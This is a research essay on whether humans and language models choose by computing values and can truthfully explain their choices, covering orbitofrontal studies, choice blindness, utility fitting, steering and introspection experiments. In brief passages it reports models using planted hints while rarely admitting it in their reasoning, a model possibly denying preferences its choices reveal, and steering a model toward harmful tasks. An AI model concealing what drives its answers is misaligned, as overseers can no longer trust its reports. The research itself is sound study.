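Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally chooses by computing values. A value, in their sense, is a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers food, water, leisure and everything else. They accept that the brain may be able to compute such numbers when it has to. But a thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without computing a value for either, and someone looking for a flat can compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are similar.

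Their main alternative is that the brain learns a policy directly. They describe a learning method with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation, averaged over the available actions. If an action turns out better than the critic expected, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it, and if it turns out worse, the actor becomes less likely to repeat it. The actor is like a table reader, except that it fills in its own table as it learns. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions, so it always takes the third. Someone who read these strengths as values would conclude that the fourth action was as bad as the first, although it yields as much juice as the third.

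Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which people seem to choose this way. The participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to take the punishing one, which they had learned to favour over its partner. Values stored on one fixed scale can't explain this, but values stored relative to each pair could, so the experiment doesn't rule out stored values of every kind.

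The neurons may also track something other than value. In an early study, neurons responded weakly to an option paired with a better one, but strongly to the same option paired with a worse one. This looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. Besides, researchers estimate value from choices, so anything that influences choices, including attention, will correlate with the estimates.

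Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Neurons that represent value should respond to a new combination of two pictures, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, as they do to one picture promising 0.2 ml. Their response should also stay the same when familiarity alone makes an animal prefer an option whose value hasn't changed. This second condition raises a problem that Hayden and Niv consider insurmountable. To distinguish neurons that represent value from neurons that represent preference, researchers need cases in which value and preference differ, but they have no measure of value apart from preference.

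The stimulation experiment answers the objection that the evidence is only correlational. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites it as showing a causal link between the values in these neurons and choices. But the prediction worked because the neurons adjust to the options on offer, and Hayden and Niv give this dependence on the alternatives as one reason to doubt that the neurons use a common scale. The experiment is good evidence that a graded quantity attached to each juice influences choice, but it doesn't show that the brain values everything on a single scale.

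Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex has had mixed results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that inactivating the middle part in rats did not change how they chose between goods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The inactivation was working, because it disrupted the same rats' performance on another task. By contrast, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that inactivating the outer part in mice made the relative value of two juices change erratically.

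Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose value they have already experienced. They think it may represent the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict outcomes and their value. Other regions could also supply values when the orbitofrontal cortex is inactive. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists three that contain value signals. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, electrical stimulation of the ventral striatum made monkeys more or less likely to take the object on the screen, depending on the site.

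### Explanations for choices people didn't make

A rat can pass the devaluation test without any model of itself. Researchers have mostly studied people to find out whether a self-model describes the mechanism correctly, because people can give reasons for their choices.

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the processes behind their choices and mostly explain them with plausible guesses. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

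The stockings were identical, so any difference in quality that the shoppers mentioned was imaginary and can't have been the reason for their choice. Psychologists call such sincere but false explanations confabulation. But the shoppers' denials may have been partly right. If a shopper examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless an earlier one had seemed better, she would favour the right-hand end without caring about position. Because the shoppers had no real difference in quality to report, the study is also a poor guide to choices between things that differ.

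Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used options that did differ. In 2005, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70 per cent of the swaps were still undetected after the experiment.

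This failure to notice is called choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. Some of Johansson's participants explained their choice by citing a feature that only the swapped-in face had, so that feature cannot have been their reason for choosing the other face. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that explanations of swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in how certain, specific or emotional they were.

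The swap tests whether people keep track of what they chose and whether their explanations follow the photograph they are holding. It doesn't show that people invent all their explanations this way, since a true account can sound as confident as a false one. A participant could have chosen a face because she liked its smile, lost track of which face it was, and then described what was attractive about the other one. Her preference would still have caused her choice, and without the swap she might have explained it correctly.

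Some participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* with 64 people who chose between photographs on a computer. The computer swapped 8 of 30 choices, and participants looked at the photograph for five seconds before explaining their choice. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, widened more after swaps, whether or not they mentioned the swap. When the researchers revealed the swaps afterwards, participants also identified some they had not mentioned.

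Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them, but it seems weaker than that. In the first of their two experiments, only 11 participants provided pupil data for unreported swaps. A wider pupil shows that something in the person registered the mismatch, but she may not have been aware of it. People who have just heard about the swaps may also partly guess which trials they were. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that every participant who reports no swap was deceived. Grassi and colleagues also found that detection depended strongly on how different the two pictures were.

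A false belief about a choice may influence later choices. When Johansson and colleagues had people choose between the same pairs of faces again, participants picked a rejected face more often if the experimenter had earlier presented it as their choice. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports similar increases within seconds of a swap. The experimenters decided which choices to swap, so the participants' existing tastes don't explain the difference.

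This resembles the table reader that rewrites its rows to match its ranking, since a false entry in the self-model leads to changes that make it partly true. But a participant who receives the rejected photograph also looks at it for longer and thinks of reasons to like it. Hayden and Niv cite evidence that directing people's attention to an option can by itself increase their preference for it. The later choice may therefore change for reasons other than the belief "I chose this one".

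### People who know how they choose

Studies of introspection need a way to tell whether a person's explanation of a choice is correct. Many early studies assumed that everyone considers all the attributes of each option and adds them up. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that only 40 per cent of their participants chose this way, so the early studies may have marked accurate reports as wrong.

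Participants each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine attributes such as size or plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which of three shortcuts they had used, if any. The researchers estimated the weights and shortcuts from the choices alone. The correlation between a participant's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

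About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. The averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the right combination, while guessing would have been right 17 per cent of the time.

A participant could have inferred her weights from her remembered choices, as an observer could. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accuracy in judging the weights. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though only the observers were paid for accuracy. Observers whose backgrounds were similar to the participant's did no better than the others, which suggests that participants weren't just applying common knowledge about people like themselves.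 Morris and colleagues think the participants' advantage most likely came from introspection.

Many specialists did not expect this result. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, and their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

The advantage could also have come from intentions. Someone who decides at the start to choose by location, and then does so, knows her weights because she set them. As in Velleman's account of intention, her self-model would have helped produce her choices. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which may have encouraged such plans.

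The researchers inferred the weights from choices, so a participant who reports her weights accurately is describing her policy and not necessarily her mechanism. She may also have missed influences that weren't on the list. A shopper could report exactly how much she cares about price and fabric without knowing that she favours whichever item is on the right. The stocking study and the new results can therefore both be correct.

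People may know less about how they make unfamiliar or complicated choices. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* examined how parents choose schools and found an average correlation of only 0.39 between the weights estimated from parents' choices and their judgements of each attribute's importance. But recalculating 2,828 choices with the weights parents said they gave changed only 464 of them, about 16 per cent. If one school is better in most respects, almost any set of weights will favour it, so a parent can be quite wrong about her weights and still predict most of her choices.

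Individuals' accuracy in Morris and colleagues' studies also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the studies' measures of ability, attention or experience reliably predicted it. People who rated themselves as more insightful were no more accurate than the others.

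## Experiments on language models

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Its developers train it on a vast amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions as an assistant. An experimenter can ask it the same question thousands of times, each time in a fresh conversation. She can read the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. She can also install a disposition by fine-tuning, which means training the network a little more on examples she chooses. If the model then describes the disposition, she can compare the description with the one she installed.

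Such an experiment can show that a report is accurate, that the state it describes caused the report, or that the same state also drives the model's choices. One of these can be true without the others. On an ordinary day, for example, the table reader accurately reports that it wants coffee, but the report comes from its self-model, not from the rows that select its drinks.

### Fitting utilities to choices

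Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of 23 language models fit a utility function. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

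A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a parrot has a mean of 1 and a goldfish a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers looked for the means and variances that best matched the recorded choices.

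Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The utility that larger models assigned to a lottery was also closer to the average of its prizes' utilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

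Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. Coherent choices alone can't establish that, since the table reader's choices fit the calculator's scores perfectly. But the researchers also trained linear probes, which try to predict an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. An observer can therefore work out the ranking from these networks' internal activity, though the probes don't show that the networks use this information to choose.

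The fitted utilities can conflict with what a model says about itself. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they note that it may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. Such a denial would misdescribe how the model chooses between sentences about lives. Those choices are weak evidence of what it would do if lives were at stake, and the exchange rate also depends on the curve the researchers fitted to the choices.

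### Changes of wording and order

Suppose a model always answers "A", whichever outcome is listed first. Averaging over the two orders gives each outcome 50 per cent, so the model looks indifferent. Averaging treats the habit as a mistake, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models picked up this habit after seeing sample questions whose correct answer always came first. In other tests it describes, models used hints that researchers had planted about the right answer, but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers.

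Forcing a choice can also create a ranking where a model would otherwise have none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies how the method of questioning affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences. It let models facing a moral dilemma answer that both actions were equally good or that it depended. It left these answers out of the ranking and counted them separately as a sign of indeterminacy.

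*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas, repeated them with a note naming the values behind each action, and counted how often the decision stayed the same. Larger models were typically more consistent. Training a model to behave as an assistant also generally made it more consistent, although one small Llama 3 model was an exception. This agrees with the trend in *Utility Engineering*. But *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that one model's preferences between the near and the distant future were unstable and inconsistent. Coherence on average over 500 outcomes doesn't guarantee a stable preference about any particular subject.

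### Changing the state behind a choice

Experimenters can test whether a state affects choices by altering that state. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model chose between two tasks. The researchers added a pattern of internal activity, which they call the preference vector, to the model's activity at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. The model's choices shifted toward the task where the vector was added, even when one task was harmful and the other benign. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. Steering the model away from a task was easier than steering it toward one. When both tasks were benign, subtracting enough of the vector from one made the model always choose the other, while adding it to one made the model only slightly more likely to choose that task.

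This is good evidence that a state inside the model can change its choices, but the model might make little use of that state when nobody interferes. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three properties of information in a network. Information is available if the network encodes it, recruited if the network uses it in choosing without intervention, and susceptible if changing it can change the decision. In the base version of Qwen2.5, which has had no assistant training, the researchers found information about a game's incentives that the model used only weakly, yet amplifying it changed the model's choices. The probes in *Utility Engineering* establish availability, and the preference vector establishes susceptibility as well. Showing that a model normally relies on a state would take other evidence, such as its choices becoming less orderly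 when the state is removed.

A network processes text in a series of layers, and the layer where a probe reads a preference most accurately may be the wrong one for changing it. In the study of temporal preferences, a probe at layer 26 identified the model's orientation with 99.2 per cent accuracy, but interventions worked best at layers 19 to 22. The preference vector's influence likewise peaked several layers before the one where a probe generalised best. This is probably because later layers already contain the decision. In the study of strategic choice, removing the part of an intervention aligned with the answer largely eliminated its effect at a late layer, but the effect at an earlier layer survived. A very accurate probe may therefore be detecting the result of a choice rather than its cause.

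### Predicting one's own answers

None of those interventions required the model to describe itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour, meaning information that an outsider with the same evidence would lack. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on questions about how it would respond to various prompts, such as what the second character of its reply would be or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama and tested both models on new sets of prompts.

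Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time, although it was the more capable model. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. More training examples didn't close the gap. Without training, GPT-4o scored only 32.6 per cent on itself, about the same as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question.

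Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on answers from another company's model to change that behaviour. The new examples contained no questions about the model itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. This suggests that the predictions depend partly on whatever now produces the model's answers.

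Binder and colleagues propose that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". If this is right, the report is accurate and has the right cause, because the state that would have produced the answer also produces the report. But the report is about an output, and the model could give it without representing any want or reason. They didn't test this mechanism directly, but it would explain why their models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would give in when a user questioned their answer. Llama scored 74.5 per cent when predicting its own behaviour, and GPT-4o scored 76.5 per cent when predicting Llama's.

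In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two models are very different. A fairer comparison would use nearly identical models. Song and colleagues therefore tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used to start training.

Researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two sentences in each pair, one grammatical and one not. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, but they didn't. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, and the similarity between two models explained how well one's answers matched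 the other's probabilities. The researchers found the same when they asked which word should come next, including in nonsense text with no correct continuation.

Song and colleagues' result gives strong reason for caution about Binder and colleagues' comparison. However, the questions were about English, so a model could answer them from what it had learned about grammar without using its own probabilities. Song and colleagues also did not train their models to predict their own behavior, and they acknowledge that other settings, such as larger commercial models, might produce a positive result.

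Later tests have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Both improved substantially, but a model trained on the other's behaviour judged it as well as the other model did, so the improvement seems to have come from the training data. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces tests designed to exclude outside inference and reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, though success on one task doesn't readily carry over to another.

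The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result. Models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, than at predicting other models'. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Describing an installed preference

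In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained broader traits into models by fine-tuning them on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour that never named the trait. They then asked the models about themselves in conversations that contained none of the examples, and the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy. Other models, trained to write insecure code, could state that their code was insecure.

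Song and colleagues suggest that the models' original training data may have linked this kind of behaviour with these descriptions. Unsafe code, for example, is often described as unsafe in text. Learning to write unsafe code could therefore make a model more likely to give that description without examining anything inside itself. The report would then be accurate because of general knowledge.

To make general knowledge less useful, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, installed random numbers. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. Each character had five weights between −100 and 100. Suppose Macbeth's weight for natural light is 80 and his weight for ceiling height is −40. If one flat scores 0.5 higher for light and 0.6 higher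 for ceilings, and the two are otherwise equal, the difference is

80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.6 = 16,

so Macbeth takes it. The models saw 50 such choices for each character but never saw the weights.

After fine-tuning, the models mostly made the choices that the weights required. Plunkett and colleagues used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was actually using, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 before fine-tuning. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so the models couldn't have guessed his weights from what people usually like.

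The researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the averages that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. Reports also improved for characters the models had never trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The models relied on their own assumptions about what those characters would like.

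These reports are fairly accurate, and the weights they describe fit the models' choices. But the experiment doesn't show whether the state behind the choices also caused the reports. Plunkett and colleagues say that the fine-tuning might have installed a disposition to make certain choices and, as a side effect, a separate disposition to describe them. The training would then be a common cause of the choices and the reports, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. Also, the models were describing Macbeth's weights, which they could know as facts about a character.

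*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows that this worry is realistic. The researchers trained a model to report signals inside its own network, such as the activity of a neuron. After ordinary training on correct reports, the model did well when the signal varied naturally with the text, but when the researchers changed the signal themselves, its reports mostly didn't reflect the change. The model had learned to estimate the signal from other information that usually accompanied it, which the researchers call causal bypass. Adding such interventions to the training removed most of the problem. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models only on correct reports, so better accuracy isn't enough to show that the models had learned to introspect.

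### Noticing an inserted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) began with the intervention. He tested nine Claude models made by Anthropic, his employer.

1. He recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered a request to talk about a word, such as "dust".
2. He subtracted the average activity for other words. The remainder represents what is distinctive about "dust".
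3. In a new conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
4. He added the recorded pattern to the model's activity while it answered.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, identified the inserted thought correctly, and said it had detected a thought before mentioning the word. If the word had come first, the model could have inferred the insertion from its own output. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect anything. Lindsey also inserted the patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the right answer was "no", and the model didn't say "yes" more often.

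The successes show that an internal state can cause an accurate report of itself. Most trials failed, however, and in some failures the state affected what the model wrote without producing a correct report. With "ocean" inserted, the model in one answer denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The successes also do not show that the model monitors itself in everyday use. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the inserted concept.

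In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, mainly Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. With suitable prompts, both detected insertions at moderate rates and produced no false alarms. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought about as often in trials without an insertion (42.3 per cent) as in trials with one. In a third model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to detect insertions appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training on good answers alone.

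They also found part of the mechanism. Some patterns of activity, which they call gates, make the model answer "no" by default. An inserted concept activates other patterns in earlier layers that suppress the gates. A general push towards "yes" can't fully explain detection. For 23.3 per cent of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tested, adding the difference between the two concepts triggered detection, and so did subtracting it.

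Post-training may also hide some of the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the activity associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The success rate depends partly on which character the network is portraying. The model detected insertions best when it answered as an assistant, and it made up detections when the prompt asked it to write a story about an AI.

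Models' reports that something is unusual seem better grounded than their reports of what it is. Macar and colleagues found that naming the concept relies on largely different mechanisms than detecting it, in later layers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an insertion even when they couldn't reliably name it. Their wrong guesses were confabulations, which tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

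Even correct detection may require very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the model's activity at one of them and asked it to identify that sentence. In their best setting, the base model was right 89.6 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was only 37.7 per cent when they made the change a few layers later. The base model's high accuracy doesn't contradict Macar and colleagues' finding about base models, because a model that says "yes" too readily can still identify where its activity was altered.

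Rubin and colleagues then trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time. A large disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model that can report this trace does not necessarily have access to subtler states, such as its reasons for a choice.

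### Reports about what the model meant to say

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing how a model reports on its own choices. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and sometimes explained why it had used it.

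Johansson's card trick changed what people saw, but in Lindsey's experiment the text was the same in both conditions, so the change in the model's answer came from its earlier internal state. The model used that state as evidence of what it had intended and wrongly concluded that it had meant to write the word. Lindsey had written the word, so the state that caused the model's report had not caused the output.

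An experimenter could test whether the same preference causes a model's choices and its reports by altering the state that determines how much weight the model gives to ceiling height when it chooses between flats. If the model then chose different flats and reported a correspondingly different weight, the state would have caused both. The experimenter would also have to check that the model relies on this state when nobody alters it. Plunkett and colleagues measured choices and reports but didn't alter the underlying state. Lindsey altered a state and measured reports, but the state represented a thought about something like dust or bread rather than a preference.
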